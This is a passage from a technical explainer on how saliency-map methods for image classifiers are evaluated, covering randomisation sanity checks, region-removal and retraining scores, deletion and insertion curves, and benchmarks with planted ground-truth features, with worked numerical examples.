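Trained weights aren't independent random draws, so the proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks. In a trained VGG16, Nie and colleagues found a partial recovery, in which the maps kept the cat but lost much of the background. They then loaded trained weights into a random network, starting with the layers closest to the input. Each group of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background, but training the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what the convolutional layers have learned. Its maps show which patches get through those layers, but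 reveal little about how the network uses them to choose a class.

Two further experiments support this. Across 10,000 images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation. In the other experiment, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

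### How relevance forgets its class

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a wider group of methods, including excitation backprop and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that passes back only positive contributions. These methods multiply the relevance by one matrix per layer, each with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices tends towards rank 1, and a rank-1 matrix sends every starting vector in the same direction.

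Suppose the starting relevance is (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another, and that every layer passes 0.7 of the first value plus 0.4 of the second to the first unit below it, and the rest to the second unit.

| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

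After five layers, the two explanations are nearly identical. The class can still change the overall size of the scores, but rescaling the map for display removes that difference. Negative entries can prevent the explanations from converging. If every layer instead turns (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), the two vectors stay at right angles no matter how many layers they pass through.

The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of matrices that approaches a limit, and it excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers mix relevance only between neighbouring positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower. Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the vectors converge in practice. They sent pairs of random relevance vectors back through networks including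 VGG16 and ResNet-50. With almost all the modified methods, the vectors ended up in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class in the same trained network. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, positive-only LRP gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". This test leaves the network intact, so it avoids many of the later objections to randomisation.

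Two methods did not converge. The basic version of LRP keeps negative contributions, and DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed that feature from DeepLIFT, it converged too. The contrastive version of excitation backprop, which did well in the pointing game, responds more to the class because it changes the final layer, but the layers below still converge.

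Sixt and colleagues suggest that users hadn't noticed because, without known correct maps, "it is easy to blame the network for unreasonable explanations". They add that the usual test images contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) tried to cover both groups of methods with one theory. They extended Nie and colleagues' result to other rules that filter out negative signals, and to random weights that favour no particular direction, whether or not they follow a normal distribution. They also challenged the rank-1 explanation, which implies that the maps ignore the later layers and so shouldn't be affected by any change to them. When they deleted most of the weights instead of randomising them, for example by keeping only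 0.25 per cent of a layer's inputs, the maps lost much of their content. The later layers therefore matter to some extent, but mainly because enough active units have to remain. The maps still don't work as explanations of a class, since replacing the learned weights with random ones changes them very little.

### Should the maps have changed at all?

The tests assume that a correct map would look different after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that this depends on the task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it because there is nothing else to respond to. Correct maps for the two networks may then look alike, so their similarity is not evidence against the method.

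They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's:

- A network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Two networks saw the same images, in which a digit appeared with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. One had to name the digit and the other the added shape.
- A network saw two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

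Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, it highlighted the digit or the shape depending on the task, and it highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. The plain gradient did the same, and they conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

Their experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But they fit well with Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers filter the image, because a network whose task never requires the baboon can learn to filter it out early. Nie and colleagues, like Sixt and colleagues, found that one network gives the same map for different classes, and the new tasks don't test for this failure. The evidence also consists mostly of a few example maps judged by eye.

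Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, question the randomisation test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that guided backpropagation and LRP did badly in this test but clearly beat the plain gradient in tests that hide the highlighted regions. They offer several reasons why a good map may change little when a network's layers are randomised from the top down.

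Random upper layers can't recover what the lower layers have discarded. If the first 12 layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomization. In VGG16, a lake and some grass did stay dark in the LRP maps when only the layers above the twelfth were random.

Randomising a layer also hardly changes the output of some networks, such as ResNets, where each block's input goes around the block as well as through it. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

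Finally, the image regions that excite the lower layers most usually continue to dominate the output when the layers above them are random. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and the activations in one group are ten times those in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's has only about a 3 per cent chance of exceeding it. Zheng and colleagues dispute that this explains the insensitive maps. They made maps from only the weakest tenth of the active units in a layer, and in the higher layers these looked the same as maps from the strongest tenth.

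These arguments justify some similarity while the lower layers are still trained. They don't apply once every layer is random, and they don't explain why two classes should have nearly identical maps in an intact network.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues' objection to the similarity measure is harder to answer. For two maps A and B with the same average brightness in a patch, SSIM is

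(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where C is a small constant. If B is random noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the SSIM. A method that returned fresh noise for every network would therefore get an almost perfect score, though it would reveal nothing about any of them. Gradient maps are already noisy, which lowers their similarity whether or not they respond correctly to the change in the network.

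This is why a lower similarity doesn't make one method better than another. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), for example, modifies gradient times input so that the outline of a 3 disappears when the network has learned from shuffled labels. That removes a misleading feature of the original maps but doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the ones the network uses. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

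Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs. One averages over several samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other replaces the similarity measure with a check of whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random. This avoids rewarding a method that is equally noisy before and after, but it assumes that a random network should have a more complex map. Guided backpropagation may pass this check for the wrong reason, because in Nie and colleagues' experiments it reproduced every detail of the photograph for a random VGG16 and dropped the background for the trained one.

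### What a pass or a failure can show

A map that fails the randomisation test is insensitive to whatever the randomisation destroyed, provided that the network's behaviour changed, the task was one where the map should change, and the comparison kept the signs of the map's values where they matter. Such a map is unsuitable for finding faults in that part of the network. Guided backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers, where the network chooses between classes, but not to everything the network has learned.

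Researchers sometimes conclude more from a passed randomisation test than it shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original test to a newer kind of image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. But maps of random noise would also pass, because they would differ just as much before and after.

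Even a method that responds to the weights for good reasons can pass the test and still mislead. Randomizing the weights would generally change the gradient maps of the two small husky networks from earlier, so the gradient would pass for both. But the trained networks have identical maps, so the maps can't show which network learned the shortcut.

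## Can hiding the highlighted pixels show that a map is right?

Randomising a network's weights can expose a map that doesn't depend on what the network learned, but it can't show that a map marks the right pixels. A more direct test is to hide the pixels that the map ranks highest and see how far the class score falls. The two small husky networks from earlier have the same gradient map, which highlights the snow, but hiding the snow lowers the shortcut network's score much more. The test therefore supports the map for the shortcut network and counts against it for the sound one.

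### Removing regions in order

Samek and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called region perturbation. They sort the regions of an image by their importance on the map, overwrite them one after another from the top, and record the class score after each step. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0 to L and averaged over all images.

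Here L is the number of regions removed, x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image without its top k regions. A good map makes the score fall early, which gives a large AOPC.

Suppose a photograph's score of 10 is the sum of contributions from four regions: 6 from the dog's face, 3 from its body, 1 from the snow and 0 from the sky. A hidden region contributes nothing.

| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
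|---|---|---|
| Face, body, snow, sky | 10, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 7.0 |
| Body, face, snow, sky | 10, 7, 1, 0, 0 | 6.4 |
| Random, on average | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 5.0 |
| Sky, snow, body, face | 10, 10, 9, 6, 0 | 3.0 |

AOPC depends only on how a map ranks the regions. A map that gives them 100, 99, 98 and 0 has the same AOPC as one that gives them 6, 3, 1 and 0, even though the first badly exaggerates the snow. But regions stay hidden once removed, so the test can detect a backup input that ordinary occlusion misses. With max(a, b), the score falls when both inputs are gone.

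### Relevance propagation against gradients

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397. They overwrote 100 patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, which changed 15.7 per cent of each image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ranked first on all three collections, the deconvnet second and gradient maps last. The gradient maps' worse-than-random result on SUN397, described earlier, comes from this experiment.

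All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because it doesn't use LRP's conservation rule. The formula indeed doesn't use that rule, but the result also depends on the fill. In an appendix, they compared four fills and found that blurring the patches or replacing them with average colours hardly lowered the score, while random colours lowered it quickly. They tested only LRP maps in this comparison, so we can't tell from it whether another fill would have suited the other methods better.

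The test also favours methods that estimate each pixel's contribution to the output over those that measure the output's sensitivity to each pixel. The low AOPC of gradient maps therefore doesn't mean the derivatives are wrong.

AOPC depends on the network as well as on the method that produced the map. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, it rose along with the network's accuracy during training. Suppose a second network uses the four regions more evenly, with contributions of 3, 3, 2 and 2. A perfect map of this network gives scores of 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0, for an AOPC of 5.4, while a map of the first network that wrongly puts the body before the face gets 6.4. Because a low AOPC can come from either the network or the method, the measure is more useful for comparing methods on the same network and the same images.

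### Does the score fall only because the image looks strange?

In the four-region example, hiding a region only removes its contribution. In a real image, the network also responds to the fill, as it does with occlusion maps, so the score may fall just because the image is unlike those the network was trained on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of the intact test images correctly, but only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged images still contained most of the useful information, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the damage being unfamiliar.

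They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Train five networks for each setting and average their accuracy.

The lower the accuracy, the better the map is supposed to be. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed from ImageNet, the results were:

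| Order of removal | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than a random order, while the three basic methods did worse. Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal, but in their figures guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed.

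Gradients did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed values, which put pixels with large negative derivatives last. When they squared the values before ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Simonyan and colleagues' original gradient maps use absolute values, so the worse-than-random result doesn't apply to them.

### A new network may use different pixels

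Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but the new network isn't the one that the map describes. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow, and a faithful map marks the snow. If we remove the snow from every training image, a new network can learn to recognise the dog instead and still be accurate. The map then scores poorly on ROAR, even though it correctly identified the original classifier's shortcut.

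Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that redundant information can keep accuracy from falling. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, treats ROAR more as a measure of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important, so they removed those first. Without retraining, the linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs began to disappear, which showed that the ranking was bad.

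But this example also supports the objection. All 16 inputs contain a shared disturbance, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative ones to help cancel it, just as the model in Haufe and colleagues' example uses the second sensor. The original model's accuracy fell because it did rely on those 12 inputs. After retraining, the model can cancel the disturbance using only the four informative inputs. ROAR correctly found which inputs were informative, but it didn't show which ones the original model used.

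Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed area also matters. They removed 90 per cent of the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species without using any map. Retrained networks reached 62.0 per cent accuracy when the pixels were chosen at random, but only 5.3 per cent when a single random rectangle was removed. A rectangle that large can cover the whole bird, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves traces of everything in the picture.

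This gives smooth maps an advantage. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions. Song and colleagues found that differences in smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy between maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' large lead may come from the shape of their maps.

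In a two-pixel example from Song and colleagues, the label always equals the first pixel, and the second is irrelevant. One map marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others, so it contains information about the network. A rule that always marks the first pixel contains no such information, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing that pixel always removes the label.

### Deletion and insertion

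Most researchers avoid the computation of retraining by using two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with *RISE*. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as the top pixels are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a blurred image and is the area under the curve as the original pixels return, most important first, so higher is better. In the four-region example, with the model's score expressed as a fraction of 10, the correct order gets a deletion score of 0.25 and an insertion score of 0.75.

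On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, *RISE* did best on both tests, scoring 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. A sliding patch of 64 × 64 pixels came last of the four methods, with 0.142 and 0.662. The same two scores are now used for language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes or adds 5 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) at each step.

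Deletion and insertion reward different things. Suppose the output is max(a, b), where a = b = 1, and two further regions, c and d, have no effect. These are the outputs for two orders:

| Order | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| a, c, b, d | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Deletion gives a better score to the order that puts both useful regions first. Insertion gives both orders the same score, because restoring a alone brings back the full output. With min(a, b), deletion gives both orders the same score, because deleting a alone destroys the output. Insertion then gives a better score to the order with both useful regions first, because both are needed to restore the output.

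*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion also favours maps that spread importance widely, because these maps restore more of the secondary evidence early. Its authors prefer deletion because it starts from the original photograph and so tests the network on images closer to it. Their own method leads the deletion benchmark, while *RISE* does especially well on insertion.

### The fill can choose the winner

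Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image as the fill for insertion because an oval region on a plain background might look like a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant value because a good classifier can often reconstruct small blurred regions from their surroundings. Both reasons are sensible, but the choice of fill can change which method scores best.

This can happen even in a linear model. In the score 3a + b from the beginning, b contributes more, but the score is more sensitive to a. Filling with zero measures contribution, so the best order starts with b, as gradient times input does. Lowering the chosen input by 0.5 instead measures sensitivity. The score then drops by 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so the best order starts with a, as the gradient does.

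Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this. For linear models, filling with zeros makes gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and *RISE* optimal for deletion. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 makes the best order depend on the gradient alone. (They name the gradient's own order as the best. But positive noise raises the score wherever the derivative is positive, so the order that lowers the score fastest is the reverse.)

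Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills, and the deletion rankings changed greatly with the fill. The insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. They conclude that insertion mostly measures how the network handles such images. The stability of the insertion rankings therefore doesn't show that they are valid.

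More realistic fills have the same drawback here as in occlusion maps. If a husky classifier relies on the snow and an image generator replaces that snow with new snow, a correct map fails the test. Picard and colleagues instead use a fill image generated to bring the inputs to the network's last layer to zero. This fill removed information with less distortion than the standard fills, but each network needs its own fill.

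The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how a poor fill can hide the differences between maps. It used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. With black patches, the deletion score was 0.355 for a random order and between 0.346 and 0.358 for the saliency methods, so the test could hardly distinguish any of them from chance. When the researchers blocked the network's attention to the patches instead of painting over them, the random order scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336. The effect of the fill was large, but the classifier was right in only 57 per cent of its test cases, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for better networks.

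### Measures of the same quality disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the measures themselves. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, but SHAP scored best if they used random colours.

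They then removed the least important pixels first, in which case a good map should keep the score high. The ranking reversed, with gradient times input last and the edge detector among the best. An edge detector marks large areas of even colour as unimportant, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little useful information, so the detector can pass this test without using the network.

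A third measure hides one pixel at a time and correlates the resulting drops in the model's output with the values on the map. Its correlation with the most-important-first measure was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. If both measured the same kind of faithfulness, they should agree much more closely.

The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 means chance agreement, the highest value was 0.48. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. An average over thousands of images may therefore identify the better method overall but be of little help in judging the map for one particular patient or photograph. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from a single network can't show how common these problems are. They add that the network, the attribution method and the measure are so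 closely linked that the cause of an inconsistent result is very hard to find.

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) found similar conflicts for networks that assign a class to every pixel. Maps made by hiding regions did best on deletion, as expected, since the map and the test use nearly the same operation. One kind of gradient map was the fastest and most stable, and another did best on insertion. Sakib and colleagues therefore don't use insertion alone to rank the methods.

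### Present practice

Researchers have responded partly by reporting more settings. *MambaLIFT* (2026) fixed the average colour as its main fill before the final test, then repeated the test with blurring. It measures the difference in results between removing the least important pixels first and removing the most important first. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses class scores instead of probabilities to avoid saturation, and reports the area over the first 5 and 20 per cent of the curve. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where the measures disagree. These practices make it harder to pick a flattering test, but agreement between tests is weak evidence if they all use similarly unnatural images.

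Some methods now optimise the test scores directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), Gu, Wang and colleagues search for the regions that best preserve a prediction when the rest of the image is hidden. They treat insertion and deletion as the practical test of faithfulness, and methods of this kind now lead on both scores.

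Such a search is a direct way to find which regions preserve the output with a particular fill. But because the method is built to do well on this test, a good score on it is not independent evidence that the map is faithful. The search can also exploit quirks in how the network reacts to the fill, as Fong and Vedaldi's unrestricted masks did.

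## How do the methods do when the right answer is known?

Tests that hide pixels are hard to interpret because nobody knows which pixels the network uses. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by planting features that determine the label, then using new images to check that the trained network uses those features.

### A letter and two boxes

Kim and colleagues generated images with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter, a box of 10 × 10 pixels and a box of 4 × 4 pixels. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. They created seven rules by labelling these combinations in different ways. Two rules depend on a single object, such as "positive if the large box is present", and the other five involve several.

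Under one rule, an image is positive only if both boxes are present. Three of the 12 combinations of objects meet this rule: both boxes alone, both with an A, and both with a B. Kim and colleagues made 6,000 training images for each of these three and 2,000 for each of the nine negative combinations, giving 18,000 images per class, and placed the objects at random. On new images, the trained network classified ten of the combinations without error. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent for both boxes with an A and 97.6 per cent for both boxes with a B. The network therefore follows the rule almost perfectly, although a letter occasionally interferes.

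To grade a map, they blurred it and kept as many of its brightest pixels as the relevant objects contain, which is 100 + 16 = 116 for the two boxes. The overlap is the area these pixels share with the objects, divided by the total area covered by the pixels and objects together. A map counts as correct if its overlap is above 0.5. This test is lenient enough that a map can pass while missing the small box completely. A map that covers the whole large box but puts its other 16 pixels on the background scores 100/132 = 0.76.

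Most of the ten methods passed on average when one object determined the label. When several objects mattered, none of them did.

Kim and colleagues prefer to measure the share of the total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, because the overlap ignores weaker highlights. In their example, every pixel scores 1 in a relevant object and 0.8 in an irrelevant one. The overlap is perfect, but the irrelevant object has 24 per cent of the attribution. By this measure, the results for several objects were slightly better. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT narrowly exceeded 50 per cent on average, and one version of LRP passed on every combination that Kim and colleagues graded for the two-box rule.

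The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation had low shares even when only one object mattered. The black background probably explains part of this. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline assign zero to black pixels, so they get a perfect score on any image that contains only the relevant object, regardless of how the network works. A plain gradient can put speckles anywhere, including on the background.

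Adding irrelevant objects made the maps worse even when the rule stayed the same, because some of the attribution moved onto the new objects. This also made networks with different rules hard to tell apart. When Kim and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same images in these networks, nearly every object was highlighted in every map. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for the network that used only the letter. Someone who didn't know the rule couldn't have worked it out from these maps.

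Even when we know the rule, the correct map isn't always clear. Another of the seven rules is "if the large box is present, go by the small box, and otherwise go by the letter", where a small box or a B means positive. For this rule, 13 of 15 methods and variants did worst on images with the large box and a B, where most highlighted the letter more than the large box. The answer key counts this as a mistake, because these images have no small box and the output is therefore negative with or without the B. But if the network returns 0 for an empty image, adding the letter before the large box raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it afterwards changes nothing. The letter's Shapley value is therefore ½, and the large box's is −½. A method that computed Shapley values perfectly would highlight both equally strongly and be marked wrong.

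### Comparing two networks on the same picture

It is often easier to establish that one network relies on an object more than another does than to say exactly how important the object is. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, therefore pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each pair gave 100,000 pictures. One network learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene. Their accuracy on different versions of the test images confirms that they use different parts of the picture:

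| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. A good method should therefore give the dog a much higher score in the object network than in the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the saliency methods.

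Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was to networks that name scenes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, they were a good clue, and removing them lowered the accuracy on forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When dogs appeared in seven or more of the ten kinds of scene, removing them made almost no difference. Grad-CAM's highlighting closely tracked how useful the dog was. The other methods' highlighting changed much less, and guided backpropagation always showed the dog's outline.

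Yang and Kim's remaining tests check for false positives, which are unimportant features that a map highlights. Removing the pasted object made the scene network more confident in 86.7 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, so the object should score lower than the part of the scene it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient scored it lower most often. In another test, they pasted in a dog and adjusted its pixels until the network's class scores were almost the same as without it. In over 80 per cent of the images, most methods still gave the dog much more importance than the scene it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient again did better. As in the randomisation tests, gradient times input and integrated gradients can outline whatever is clearly visible in the image.

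The plain gradient avoided false positives well but showed little difference between the object and scene networks. Part of its success may come from its speckles, since a method that scattered noise evenly over every image would also pass the test with the adjusted dog. Yang and Kim conclude that the choice of method should depend on which kind of error matters most.

### Faults in the data, the model and the input

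Saliency maps are supposed to help people find faults, so in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four different faults and checked which ones the maps revealed.

| Fault | How they created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the training data | Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | Importance on the background |
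| Wrong training labels | Labels swapped for 10 per cent of the images | Similar maps with right and wrong labels |
| Damaged model | Random weights in the upper layers | No visible change with methods such as guided backpropagation |
| Unfamiliar test images | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other things | Maps that often looked normal |

The test with a background shortcut gave the clearest result. The network scored 97 per cent on backgrounds without any animals, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the background. The similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the 15 methods, but below 0.08 for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They also report similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 with a different reference, but that reference is made partly from the method's own map of the empty background,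 so a high value partly reflects similarity between two maps from the same method.

The result for wrong labels is harder to interpret. The test compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and the other with a wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps are a poor tool for finding mislabelled images. But the methods may not be at fault. The network trained with wrong labels matched 93.2 per cent of its training labels, 10 per cent of which were wrong. If it got all the correctly labelled images right, it had learned only about a third of the wrong labels, and would have treated most mislabelled images much as a network with the right labels does. Even if it had learned to call a dog a bird, it could still have relied on the part of the image that shows the dog.

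For the unfamiliar images, the maps' appearance was more misleading than their rank correlation. Gradient maps of the same item of clothing from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits looked alike, with a similarity of 0.70. But their rank correlation was 0.001, so they ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. The testers firmly rejected the networks with the other faults, but mainly because of the wrong breed predictions, not the maps.

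### Leaving the network no alternative

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* assumes that a network which succeeds on backgrounds alone doesn't use the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found it accurate with only the background, with only the animal and with both. Either feature is enough, just as either input can make max(a, b) large, so a map that highlights the animal isn't necessarily wrong. They also point out that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, which is itself evidence of a dog. They raise similar objections to the benchmark by Yang and Kim.

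Their own procedure makes the original content of the picture useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species.
2. Give each photograph a new label by tossing a coin, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
3. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with the positive label.
4. Train a ResNet-34 on the result and measure its accuracy on new photographs prepared in the same way.

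A network that ignores the artefact will be right half the time on average. Its chance of reaching 95 per cent on 200 test photographs is less than one in 10⁴³, so a network that reaches 95 per cent must be using the artefact.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on photographs of pairs of easily confused species, with five kinds of artefact: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random noise and a watermark. Seventy passed 95 per cent accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall on the area where the artefact can appear. This also holds for photographs without the artefact, because its absence makes them negative.

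None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, ahead of Grad-CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. On average, it put 69 per cent of its attribution in an area that covered 40 per cent of the image. A map that spread importance evenly would put 40 per cent there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect result. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. More visible artefacts didn't consistently get more attribution, except for watermarks with SHAP.

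Zhou and colleagues then made the bird informative again by keeping the original label with a probability r between 0.5 and 1. For a perfect network, they calculate that the artefact's share of the Shapley value should be at least

1.5 − r,

so at r = 0.8 it should get 70 per cent or more. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as r rose, as it should. But with the other artefacts there was no such trend, although SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values.

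Requiring nearly all the attribution to fall on the artefact is too strict for gradient maps. High accuracy shows which information the network needs to answer, but not that its class score depends on nothing else. Thousands of other pixels can each move the score slightly without changing the predicted class, and a faithful sensitivity map would include them.

### Rules made of AND, OR and XOR

Images are so complicated that researchers can test a network on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, avoided this by using short rows of inputs with only two or four possible values each, so they could generate every combination. The label depends on simple logical rules. AND requires all its inputs to be on, OR requires at least one, and XOR requires exactly one. Each row also contains inputs that never matter, and the researchers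 counted how often a method failed to score a needed input above all of these. They used only networks that got every test case right for these results:

| Method | Cases with a needed input ranked too low |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% |
| Deconvnet | 32% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| SHAP (KernelSHAP) | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |

None of the 14 methods reliably found all the needed inputs, and rules with XOR were generally the hardest. Two inputs are enough to see why. XOR can be written as a + b − 2ab, which is 0 at both (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so a complete method's scores for (1, 1) add up to 0. If the method also treats the two inputs alike, both get 0, the same as an input that never matters. Occlusion gives each input −1, because hiding either one raises the output to 1. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend methods that also score pairs of inputs, since a single number per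 input can't describe how the inputs interact.

They expect XOR to be rare in photographs. Recognising an object mostly means finding a combination of parts (AND) in one of many possible positions (OR), and seeing a dog doesn't rule out a cat. This is plausible for everyday objects, but they don't measure how often image classifiers use rules like XOR.

### Known pixels and the tests themselves

Known answers can also show whether deletion and insertion scores pick the right method. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used images of 8 × 8 pixels in which a four-pixel shape, a T or an L, determines the class. In the easiest task, the shape is slightly brighter than its noisy background. In the "multiplied" task, it changes the background values by multiplication, and in the "moving" task, its position and orientation vary. The table gives the average overlap between the map and the shape:

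| Map | Brighter shape | Multiplied | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
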